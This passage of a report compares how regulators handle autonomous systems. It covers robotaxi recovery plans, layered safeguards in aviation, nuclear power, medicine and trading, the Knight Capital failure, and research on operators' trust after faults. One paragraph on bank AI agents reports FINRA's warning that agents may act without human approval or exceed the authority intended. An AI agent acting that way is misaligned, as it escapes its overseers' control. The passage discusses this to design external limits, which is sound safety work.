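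To be useful, a recovery plan would need numbers that a regulator could check. Suppose 400 cars stop and cannot restart, and the company has 20 crews that can each move three cars an hour:

time to clear the streets = 400 ÷ (20 × 3) ≈ 6.7 hours

The company would need 67 crews to finish in two hours. If 300 of the cars could park themselves without a connection, the original 20 crews could clear the rest in 1 hour and 40 minutes. A regulator could set a maximum clearance time and let the company decide how to meet it, provided the company showed in a drill that it could.

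Disabling cars remotely could itself cause a fleet-level failure. Under the UN rules, a car must accept remote termination and stay disabled until someone with authority restores permission. This is a valuable last layer of defence against a dangerous software update. But if the company sent the command to a thousand moving cars at once, it could cause the same jam as a power cut. The recovery plan should therefore cover deliberate shutdowns too, perhaps by disabling cars in groups after they have parked. The UK has also pointed out that the UN rules do not require remote terminations to be recorded.

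California's emergency zones and its power to limit fleet size are a partial solution. A cap on the fleet limits how many cars can fail together, even if every other layer stops working. An order to leave a zone is less dependable because it has to reach the cars, and a power cut may also take down the mobile network.

### Industry burdens and self-written safety cases

Companies argue that different rules in every country make driverless cars more expensive without making them safer. When the EU was drafting its rules, the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2021) complained that certification authorities would not know whether to follow national requirements, EU requirements or both. At the UN forum in March 2026, the carmakers' organisation OICA praised the new texts for bridging the two treaties and asked for further harmonisation.

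The argument for uniform rules is persuasive when two countries would otherwise demand the same evidence in different formats, but weaker when their road conditions differ. *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles* (Electric Autonomy, 2026) reports that Canada plans to write its own standard based on the GTR and has asked whether winter highways and rural roads create risks that the GTR misses. Complete uniformity would also create a common cause of failure among regulators. If they all used the same flawed definition of a reportable event, for example, they would all miss the same incidents. Countries could avoid much of the duplication by accepting the same test results and safety case while keeping the power to restrict cars on their own roads.

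Some proposals would reduce the burden by requiring fewer assessments. The UK is considering approving driving systems separately from cars, so that a supplier would not have to repeat the assessment for every car model that uses its system. The UK's paper warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the Netherlands has suggested auditing how a company manages its AI, partly to avoid a new approval for every AI model update. That would speed up safety fixes, but an audit of procedures might not reveal an update that made the car worse.

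Critics of the safety-case approach object that the company writes the argument for its own product. It chooses the imaginary competent driver, most of the test scenarios and the data it presents. The UK has found requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching provision for assessing them, so a manufacturer could make claims that assessors have no specific instructions to check. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, called the UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework and cautioned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

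Defenders of company-written safety cases can argue, with some justification, that nobody else knows the system well enough to write one, and that a fixed test would only show that the car could pass that test. This makes the regulator's access to independent evidence more important. An assessor can run surprise tests before approval. After approval, the regulator can check the company's claims against police notices, road agencies' records of lane closures and complaints from fire crews. In Austin, for example, the school district documented Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses.

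## What regulators require in aviation, nuclear power, medicine and finance

Like vehicle regulators, regulators of aircraft, reactors, medical devices and trading firms deal with companies that know their own systems best but profit when those systems are approved. The regulators differ in how much they specify which safeguards a company must have.

| | Layers the rules call for | Who must show what | Autonomy allowed so far |
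|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Enough backup that no single failure causes a catastrophe | The manufacturer shows, before certification, how rarely each serious failure will occur | Conventional automation flies much of a typical flight under pilots; European proposals for AI stop at assisting people and teaming with them |
| Nuclear power | Independent levels of protection, from prevention to emergency response | The plant's licence holder shows that it controls the risks | Conventional systems shut down reactors unaided; AI mostly advises or inspects |
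| Medicine | Risk controls in the device, incident reports, recalls | The manufacturer shows that the device is safe and effective for a stated use | Some devices adjust insulin or screen for eye disease without a clinician approving each result |
| Finance | Limits on orders, ways to stop trading, market-wide halts | The trading firm maintains and reviews its own controls | Algorithms place orders without human approval |

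### Aviation

European and US rules for large aircraft require that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable and that no single failure cause one. A manufacturer therefore cannot rely on one part to prevent a catastrophic failure, however rarely that part breaks.

Engineers justify conventional flight software largely by tracing its code back to written requirements. They cannot do this for a learned component, because its behaviour comes from training. In 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acknowledged that aviation had no method for assuring the safety of AI, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*. The FAA set out its plan for developing one in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which has seven guiding principles. The agency favours introducing AI in small steps.

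The Air Current reports that the FAA treats AI as a tool, not as a human. AI therefore has to meet the standards for equipment, which are much stricter than those for pilots. A pilot qualifies through training, exams and test flights, which cover only a small part of what the pilot may face later. If AI counted as a kind of pilot, a manufacturer might ask to qualify it the same way.

According to Urban Air Mobility News, the FAA also expected to issue a policy statement in late 2024 telling applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss a route to certification early. Early disclosure is useful because a manufacturer can still add a conventional backup, while adding one to a finished aircraft could mean redesigning it.

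In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed specifications for AI trustworthiness, which it expects to maintain the current level of safety. They address AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and apply to two levels of AI, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025). Level 1 AI assists a person, for example by suggesting an airport for an emergency landing. Level 2 AI works with a person in a team, and might set up the diversion while the pilot handles the radio. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this framework to particular fields of aviation. Neither level covers an aircraft flown by a learned system without supervision.

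In aviation, the main obstacle to certification is providing evidence for learned components, not autonomy itself. In 2020 the FAA certified Garmin's Autoland, which can land a small aircraft if the pilot is incapacitated. A manufacturer that lacks evidence for a learned component could base its safety claim on a run-time monitor that meets ASTM's standard.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear regulators already demanded independent levels of protection before anyone proposed putting AI in a plant. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered how AI fits these rules in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The paper contains shared principles, which are neither requirements nor formal guidance. It sorts uses of AI by how much harm a failure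 could do and how much the AI does on its own:

| | A person can check the output first | Little or no time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little effect on safety | More flexibility in how the plant uses the AI | The plant must keep the AI maintained and up to date |
| Failure could seriously affect safety | Robust checking of every output, for example when AI helps to design a safety system | The AI must work, or a sturdier system must limit the harm, for example when AI adjusts reactor controls |

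A use of AI that looks harmless can still affect safety, even if the AI has no control over the reactor. The regulators give the example of a system that recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbines. The turbines might then shut down unexpectedly more often, which would make the reactor shut down too and put extra demands on its protection systems.

The regulators' main argument is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's case for simple guards. Nobody can yet calculate the probability that an AI component will fail, and testing alone cannot give significant assurance because the system has too many possible internal states. Complacency can also weaken human backup. Safety therefore has to come from the plant's overall design, for instance from conventional equipment that restricts the AI to a safe range of outputs. For some uses, the three regulators consider the consequences of failure so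 serious that a company would find it very hard to justify using AI at all.

ONR has since tested this reasoning on practical cases with nuclear companies. UK nuclear law is mostly goal-based and aims to reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable". ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes two proposed uses of machine learning. In both, the software is fixed and does one narrow task.

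In one example, AI inspects X-ray images of welds for defects. A radiographer would review every image in which the AI finds a serious defect, but only a sample of those it clears. The target, which is the current industry standard, is to show with 95 per cent confidence that the AI detects at least 90 per cent of serious defects. Even if the AI missed none, the test would need at least 29 defects, because a system that detects exactly 90 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.9²⁹) of finding all 29. Even 29 may be hard to collect, because these welds are made so carefully that defects are scarce.

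Suppose the AI misses 10 per cent of serious defects, and the radiographer re-examines 5 per cent of the cleared images without making a mistake. The share of defects that get past both is 0.1 × 0.95, or 9.5 per cent. The sampling is therefore a very weak layer against any one missed defect. It is more useful as monitoring, because the company could tell from a rising number of misses in the sample that the AI was getting worse. The company needs other protection against a leak from a defective weld, and ONR describes the AI as only one part of a wider set of independent levels.

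In the other case, AI visually identifies items of radioactive waste, and a conventional gamma detector checks its selections. The AI currently detects about 80 per cent of the radioactive items, whereas the existing manual process has sent no waste to the wrong place. The detector can correct the AI when it selects a harmless item, but not when it misses a radioactive one, unless the items it passes over also go through the detector. The order of the two steps therefore matters as much as the accuracy of either.

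ONR found no fundamental conflict between these proposals and existing rules, but did not give a formal regulatory position. In May, ONR (2026) added that a wider range of AI uses could be pursued safely within the existing framework. Research it had commissioned, however, found no suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences. These findings are compatible because the framework lets a company base its safety case on the rest of the plant.

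ONR also accepts that a company might start with strict controls and relax some of them as it learns how often the AI makes mistakes. That is reasonable if the company measures the mistakes directly. But a safeguard that has never had to act may still be needed, as Rasmussen's account of drift shows.

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has also brought experts together to work through a practical case in which AI monitors a nuclear plant in real time, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

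The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says a review of its regulations and more than 500 guides found the framework generally sufficient for AI. The review also identified possible gaps in 71 guides, which Dennis (2025) sorts into eight categories in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*. Some guides assume that a person will perform an action manually. Others imply that only certified professionals may do certain radiation-safety tasks, as Nuclear Engineering International reports, which leaves it unclear how much of the work software may do. NRC staff ranked writing new regulations among the least desirable solutions and preferred several kinds of guidance. But Dennis warns that without guidance, both applicants and NRC reviewers struggle to judge whether an application is complete.

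US rules also now allow some new reactors to depend less on people. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* describes a category of plant that meets its safety criteria without relying on human action to control an accident. Operators at these plants may work under a general licence instead of being licensed individually. This autonomy need not involve AI. For example, a reactor can cool itself by natural circulation, which does not depend on interpreting data correctly.

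### Medicine

In the United States, a manufacturer must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells most higher-risk devices, and usually again before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for machine learning, which developers may want to retrain every few months. In 2022 Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve planned changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The agency's guidance of December 2024 on AI-enabled devices recommends that a plan have three parts. For an insulin pump, they might be:

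1. A description of the changes. The manufacturer may retrain the software that predicts blood glucose, but may not extend its use to children.
2. A protocol for making and testing them. Each new version must predict low glucose at least as well as the present one, on data from patients whose records the engineers did not use in training.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, including how one change could affect another.

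Under the FDA's method, a manufacturer can release an update without a new submission if the update stays within the plan. The UN's proposed approach for vehicles is stricter, because an authority would assess each retrained version. The FDA's method gets improvements to patients sooner, but the agency relies on tests that the manufacturer runs after approval.

The plan also has to prevent small losses from accumulating. Suppose the protocol accepts a version that detects up to 1 per cent fewer dangerous lows than the previous one. After ten such updates, the pump could detect only 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, of the lows it originally detected, even though every update had passed. Comparing each new version with the original as well as the previous one would prevent this.

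Once a device is in use, the manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that it may have caused, generally within 30 days, or within five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm. These reports work best for sudden, visible failures. A glucose predictor that slowly becomes less accurate for older patients may never produce an event that a doctor traces to the software. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and detect such drift, but the request did not create a new duty.

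The FDA permits considerable autonomy in narrow tasks. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a clinician interpreting the image. Insulin systems on the market adjust the background dose automatically, though many still depend on the patient to enter meals. In both cases the manufacturer must justify a small task for a defined group of patients, which is much easier than justifying a car's behaviour on any street.

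### Trading limits and market halts

A bad trading algorithm can do its damage in seconds, so financial regulators require controls that act before an order reaches the market. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, and requires:

- automatic controls that block orders which would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit
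- controls that block erroneous orders, such as duplicates or orders far outside normal prices or sizes
- a written description of the controls
- a review of their effectiveness at least once a year
- an annual certificate from the chief executive that the controls comply.

EU rules for algorithmic trading require a firm to limit the price, value and volume of its orders and the number of messages it sends. The firm must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders, and its real-time monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds of an event. A kill switch cannot undo completed trades, so it does not replace the limits.

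If these controls fail, the exchanges provide another layer. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, and again at 13 per cent, unless the fall comes late in the afternoon. At 20 per cent it stops for the rest of the day. Separate rules pause trading in a single share if its price moves too far too quickly. EU law also requires exchanges to be able to halt trading after a large price movement.

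### Knight Capital

In August 2012, nearly all of Knight Capital's controls failed to contain a malfunction in its trading software. The firm handled about 10 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares. Its automated router, SMARS, split "parent" orders from other parts of the firm into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

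1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once a parent order had been filled. It did not retest Power Peg.
3. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed.
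4. On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
5. After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server ran Power Peg on customers' orders. Without the counter, it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already full.
6. While the router was still trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then began running Power Peg too.

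In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

Most of the firm's safeguards would have failed the four-condition test for a layer:

| Safeguard | What happened | What it lacked |
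|---|---|---|
| The 97 e-mails | They arrived up to an hour and a half before the market opened | Anyone who recognised them as a warning |
| A cap on order prices | It did not apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the opening | A signal it could respond to |
| The position monitor | Staff saw a large position building up, but the screen showed no limits and ran late | The power to block orders, and up-to-date figures |
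| A $2 million limit on the account that held the unmatched trades | The account grew to thousands of times this size | Any connection to the system that sent orders |
| The technology team | It tried to repair the router during live trading | Guidance on when to disconnect it |

The unconnected limit was probably the most costly gap. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they increased by nearly $2.5 million a second ($6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds), so an automatic block at $2 million would have acted in about a second. Knight lost about 7 per cent of the value of its final positions, and the same share of $2 million is $140,000. The account also held trades from other sources, so such a low limit might sometimes have stopped legitimate business, but even a limit of $100 million would have acted within a minute.

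Rule 15c3-5 already required automatic capital limits, and Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied. The review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The written description of the controls omitted important trading desks for months, and staff disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate a control or only confirm that it existed. The chief executive's certificate stated that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this wording was a drafting mistake.

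Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but never asked whether other systems could send erroneous orders. Waymo's first freeway restriction in November 2026 was too narrow in a similar way.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). The fine was less than 3 per cent of what Knight had already lost, so it can have given the firm little extra reason to be careful. The size of the penalty would matter much more for a firm whose errors mainly hurt other people.

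The exchanges' market-wide halts are poorly suited to an error like Knight's. Knight bought some stocks and sold others, so its effects on an index would partly cancel out, even though in 37 stocks it made more than half of the trades while the price moved by over 10 per cent. Pauses for individual shares suit such an error better, but they act only after prices have moved and other investors have traded at those prices.

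### AI agents in banks

Banks are beginning to use AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out a task in several steps, such as investigating a suspicious payment and then blocking the account. Supervisors have mostly responded with guidance rather than specific technical limits. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed AI risk guidelines that would apply to all financial institutions and cover AI agents. Boards and senior managers would be responsible for overseeing AI risk, and firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems and apply controls in proportion to the risk.

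The following month, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warned in its annual oversight report that an agent might act without human approval, exceed the authority its user intended or take so many steps that nobody could reconstruct its reasoning. It suggested that firms consider restricting what agents can do, tracking their actions and deciding where a person must approve them.

Knight's failure suggests enforcing those restrictions outside the agent. An agent may misread or ignore an instruction never to move more than $10,000, so the instruction is like an account limit that nobody has connected to the trading system. If the bank's payment system rejects larger transfers from that agent's login, the limit works whatever the agent does. The system should also limit the daily total, or the agent could make a thousand transfers of $9,999.

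### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies across industries. Its main safety duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness and AI that acts as a safety component in certain regulated products, including many medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system must:

- identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life
- design it to record events automatically
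- design it so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it
- make it suitably accurate, robust and secure
- collect data on its performance after sale
- report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, or 10 days after a death and 2 days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

This list names several layers but does not specify their design. For example, the Act allows backup systems as a way of achieving robustness but does not require them. Medical-device rules and technical standards therefore have to settle whether an insulin pump needs a separate limit on its hourly dose.

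The EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems, which were due to start applying in August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported these dates when the change took effect in July 2026.

The Act has little direct effect on vehicles and aircraft, which have their own approval laws. Instead, when the European Commission writes rules for those industries, it has to take into account the Act's design requirements, which cover risk management, logging, human oversight and robustness. EASA made its 2025 proposal in response. The duties to monitor a product after sale and report incidents are in another part of the Act, so for vehicles and aircraft they have to come from each industry's own rules. Algorithmic trading is not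 on the Act's list of high-risk uses and remains under financial law.

### Should regulators prescribe layers or outcomes?

Prescriptive rules can require particular layers, such as an automatic limit on orders, whereas goal-based rules require only an outcome. The argument for layers runs roughly as follows:

1. The worst failures are so rare that nobody can measure their frequency before people are hurt.
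2. An inspector can check whether a layer exists and works before any harm occurs.
3. Companies do not bear the full cost of harm to others, so left to themselves they will spend too little on protection.
4. Regulators should therefore require the layers.

The argument for outcomes starts from what regulators do not know:

1. The company understands its system better than the regulator does.
2. A list of required layers suits the designs that existed when the regulator wrote it.
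3. If companies may choose their own protections, some will find cheaper or better ones, and new designs can compete with old ones.
4. Regulators should therefore set the required level of safety and let companies decide how to reach it.

The US nuclear rule Part 53, which took effect in April 2026, gives developers of new reactors an alternative to older rules written largely around water-cooled designs. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* calls the rule a fundamental shift from prescribing the design to judging whether it achieves defined safety outcomes. The NRC expects the rule to make licensing faster and cheaper.

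Only two reactors approved under the 1989 licensing process have reached commercial operation, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026). This is weak evidence that prescriptive rules held back innovation, because construction costs and competition from cheap gas also discouraged new plants. A stronger argument is that prescriptive rules can fit new designs poorly. A rule that specifies emergency pumps for cooling water makes little sense for a reactor that contains no water, and the developer has to spend time and money obtaining an exemption.

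But even Part 53 does not rely on outcomes alone. It limits the radiation dose that a person near the plant could receive in a design-basis accident, and for other kinds of event it requires applicants to show that the design and its controls provide defence in depth, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). This is probably because applicants calculate the dose in advance, and the calculation could be wrong. Independent layers protect the public against mistakes in the analysis as well as failures in the plant.

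Under an outcome rule for rare disasters, a regulator in practice judges the quality of the company's analysis, but it can measure frequent events directly. For example, it can count how often robotaxis enter closed lanes and set a maximum rate, leaving the company to decide whether to use better cameras or better maps.

A company can comply on paper with either kind of rule. It can meet a list of required layers with an alarm that nobody answers, or an outcome rule with an impressive safety case that relies on a poor assumption. Knight's failure is not clear evidence against either kind, because Rule 15c3-5 combined them. The rule named particular controls but required only that they be "reasonably designed" to manage the firm's risks. Knight lacked some of the named controls and misjudged whether the others were adequate.

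A rule requiring a second technician to check new code could have prevented this accident, but not the loss from test data the year before. More detailed rules might also have given Knight's reviewers more boxes to tick. A requirement to demonstrate the controls would have been harder to satisfy on paper. An examiner could, without understanding the router's code, ask a firm to run its router in a test environment, feed it orders that exceed the capital limit and see whether it stops. If Knight had been asked to do this, it would have found that it had no control to stop the router at the limit.

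Cost is a stronger objection to some layers than to others. Suppose an automatic limit costs a firm $500,000 a year and would prevent a loss like Knight's $460 million. The limit pays for itself if it reduces the yearly chance of that loss by about 1 in 900, even ignoring harm to other investors. The same expense could put a small firm out of business, but a small firm can also do less damage, so requirements can vary with the amount at stake. Layers can also cause needless interventions, and the nuclear regulators advise using the simplest technology that will do the job.

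On balance, regulators should prescribe a layer when they understand the hazard, the harm would happen too quickly for people to respond, and an outsider can test the layer without knowing how the rest of the system works. Limits on trading orders and a maximum hourly dose for an insulin pump meet all three conditions. The rule should specify what the layer must do and what it must not share with the system it protects, but leave the choice of technology open, because a requirement for a camera-based monitor, for example, would be obsolete as soon as something better appeared.

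Where these conditions do not hold, the regulator has to rely more on outcomes. It cannot write a simple test for whether a car understands every kind of roadworks, but it can measure how often cars enter closed lanes and restrict the service when the rate is too high. This works only if early failures are unlikely to be disastrous, since the regulator learns from them. An AI system that controls a reactor's protection might have neither a simple layer that could contain its mistakes nor a safe way to observe them. The regulator then has good reason to refuse permission until the developers provide one or the other.

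## Operators' trust after a fault

Even when a regulator permits an autonomous service, the operators who supervise it may switch it off. For example, a nurse who has seen an insulin pump give a wrong dose might set doses by hand for the rest of the year. Operators' trust usually falls sharply after a fault, but it often recovers if the system goes back to working well and the operators can see that it does. The evidence therefore only partly supports the common claim that one serious fault does lasting damage to trust.

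### Justified and unjustified refusal

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person then does. Whether relying on the system is wise depends on how well it performs compared with the alternative, which gives four cases:

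| | The system does better than the person would | The system does worse |
|---|---|---|
| The operator uses it | **Justified use:** F-16 pilots leave automatic ground collision avoidance switched on | **Overuse:** the safety driver in Tempe looks at her phone while the car fails to recognise a pedestrian |
| The operator refuses it | **Needless refusal:** workers in some paper mills reject automatic controllers and lose their benefits | **Justified refusal:** the crew flying the Lion Air 737 MAX the evening before it crashed cut power to the tail motor |

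Researchers often call overuse of a system "misuse" and needless refusal to use it "disuse". Hobbs and Li point out that people can trust a system without using it safely, and vice versa.

After a single fault, an operator may not know whether it is right to stop using a system. Suppose an insulin pump normally makes a dangerous mistake in 1 dose in 500, and a nurse setting doses by hand makes one in 200. Over 10,000 doses, switching off the pump would raise the number of dangerous mistakes from 20 to 50. But if the pump's glucose sensor has drifted and its error rate is now 1 in 50, leaving it on would cause 200. One wrong dose is consistent with either error rate. Switching off the pump until an engineer finds the cause is therefore sensible, but refusing to use it a year after a successful repair would probably be needless.

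### Calibrated trust

Lee and See say that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trust should also have good resolution, meaning that it changes noticeably when the system's capability does. An operator's trust has poor resolution if it is almost the same for a pump that works correctly 99 per cent of the time as for one that works correctly 70 per cent of the time.

Trust can also be more or less specific. After a robotaxi drives into a closed lane, a remote operator whose trust is specific becomes wary of how it handles roadworks but still trusts it at ordinary junctions. Trust can be specific in time too, falling when fog arrives and rising when it clears.

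A large loss of trust after one fault may be well calibrated. If a manufacturer claims that its pump makes a dangerous mistake once in a million doses, the chance of seeing one in the first 100 doses is about 1 in 10,000. A nurse who sees one has good reason to doubt the claim. If the manufacturer had claimed a rate of 1 in 100, the chance would have been about 63 per cent, and the same fault would give her little reason to doubt it.

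According to Hobbs and Li, people generally assume at first that automation is perfect and quickly lose trust in it when it makes a mistake. It is therefore risky to present a system as faultless.

### The simulated pasteurisation plant

The best-known experiments on how trust changes over time used a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could control its pumps and heating by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. They rated their trust repeatedly over many trials while the experimenters introduced faults.

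Lee and Moray used the results of one such experiment in 1992 to write an equation for trust. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reproduce it:

trust now = 0.570 × previous trust − 0.740 × fault now + 0.296 × previous fault + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × previous performance

Trust ranges from 1 to 10 and performance from 0 to 100. The fault term is a code of 1, 2, 3 or 4, for faults that made the plant differ from the operator's setting by 15, 20, 30 or 35 per cent respectively.

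Suppose performance is steady at 70, which gives a trust rating of about 8. A fault of the largest size then occurs, and performance drops to 50 for as long as it lasts. The equation predicts:

| Trial | Trust if the fault lasts one trial | Trust if the fault continues |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 (fault begins) | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
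| 5 | 7.8 | 1.8 |

After a brief fault, operators' trust drops steeply, quickly recovers in part, and then returns more slowly towards its original level. Lee and See report that when a fault continued in the experiment, trust fell until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it.

The equation does not prove that trust recovers fully, because it cannot represent permanent damage. In the equation, only 57 per cent of any earlier change in trust carries over to the next trial, so the effect of a single fault must eventually disappear. Lee and See report that trust in this experiment did not recover fully when the automation became reliable again.

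Distrust may persist after a fault partly because of how operators respond to it. An operator who takes over a pump by hand no longer sees how well the automatic controller would have run it. Operators who distrust the controller use it less, so they see less evidence that could restore their trust. A small difference in trust between two operators could therefore grow large, because one leaves the controller on and sees it work while the other switches it off.

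*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments with the plant. Operators chose between manual and automatic control according to their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own ability. A model that combined these two factors with an allowance for each person's general bias accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. Part of that fit comes from the allowance for individual bias, so the model would probably predict a new operator's choices less well.

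In Lee's fourth experiment, operators checked automation more often when they distrusted it, and Muir and Moray found the same pattern. Since people watch reliable systems too little, a moderate loss of trust after a fault could make an operator a better supervisor.

Lee and See report that a fault in one controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. This suggests that operators can limit their distrust to the part that failed, at least when they can tell the parts apart. That is harder with an end-to-end driving system, where a single AI model does everything.

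### Rejecting a system after seeing it err

Other experiments found a stronger reaction. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies in which students judged whether photographs of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. An automatic aid gave its own answer. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err.

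Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would perform. Participants chose whether their bonus for accurate forecasts would depend on a statistical model or on human judgment. In the first study, about two-thirds of those who had not seen the model's forecasts chose the model, compared with about a quarter of those who had seen the forecasts and their errors. Rejecting the model was needless, because it was more accurate than people. In the studies about students, people's errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's.

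These results show that people can reject a system that outperforms them, but are weak evidence that the loss of trust lasts. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' study made a single choice soon after seeing the model's errors. They had little chance to change their minds, unlike a nurse who works with a pump for weeks. They also saw many small errors rather than one serious fault.

### What changes the size of the loss

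In research reviewed by Lee and See, people whose automation was unreliable at first trusted and used it less, even after it improved. Trust held up better when reliability began high and then declined. If a hospital introduces an unfinished pump and improves it later, nurses may therefore continue to distrust it.

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) showed in *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* that mistakes on easy tasks particularly damage operators' trust. An operator who sees a car miss a row of bright cones in daylight may reasonably ask what else it would miss. But different tasks are difficult for machines and people, so a mistake that looks foolish to a person may be weak evidence of how well the system does the rest of its job.

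False alarms and misses affect different kinds of reliance. After several false alarms, an operator may respond slowly to the next alarm or ignore it. After a miss, the operator may stop assuming that silence means all is well, and start checking the raw data. A miss may cause more harm at the time, but false alarms are usually more frequent and more annoying. This is why the developers of automatic ground collision avoidance worked hard to prevent needless interventions. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect.

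Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced operators' trust more than a large, constant error. An operator can correct for a gauge that always reads 10 units too high, but not for one that is sometimes 3 too high and sometimes 3 too low. People also continued to rely on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. However, Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance.

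Trust after a fault also depends on how well the operator can manage without the system. When a car navigation aid made errors, drivers' trust and reliance fell further in a city they knew than in an unfamiliar one. Similarly, an experienced nurse may stop using a pump sooner than a new colleague would, and with better reason if her own doses are more accurate.

The effect of a fault's severity is harder to study because researchers cannot expose volunteers to real danger. Raeth and Reising added danger to the trust equation to predict how combat pilots would respond to faulty decision aids. In their simulation, an experienced pilot's trust fell to 45 per cent of its maximum after the first of seven faults and eventually to 19 per cent. But they assumed the size of danger's effect, and the figures depend on that assumption. They also cite an experiment by Victor Riley, an automation researcher,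 in which danger did not affect trust until the second failure.

Riley suggested that pilots who can do a task by hand will switch automation off quickly when it fails and be slow to switch it back on after it recovers. This would make sense if switching a faulty system back on by mistake could kill the pilot, while waiting only meant some extra work.

Operators can also be justified in refusing to use an aid with a poor record. Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, combined results from 20 studies and concluded that aids with a reliability below about 70 per cent were worse than no aid. Lee and See report that trust drops steeply below some level of reliability, but estimates of that level range from 60 to 90 per cent, depending on the system and setting.

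### Following a robot that has failed

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) found that people followed a robot in an apparent emergency even after seeing it make a mistake. The robot led each of 26 participants to a meeting room, but for half of them it first went to the wrong room. The experimenters then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot pointed towards an exit that the participants had not used, although they could have left the way they came in. All 26 followed the robot.

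This is strong evidence that people do not always stop relying on a system after a visible fault. It is weaker evidence about trust, because people in smoke have little time to think, and some may have assumed that a university would not let an unsafe robot guide them. The earlier mistake was also minor, and finding a meeting room is a different task from finding a fire exit.

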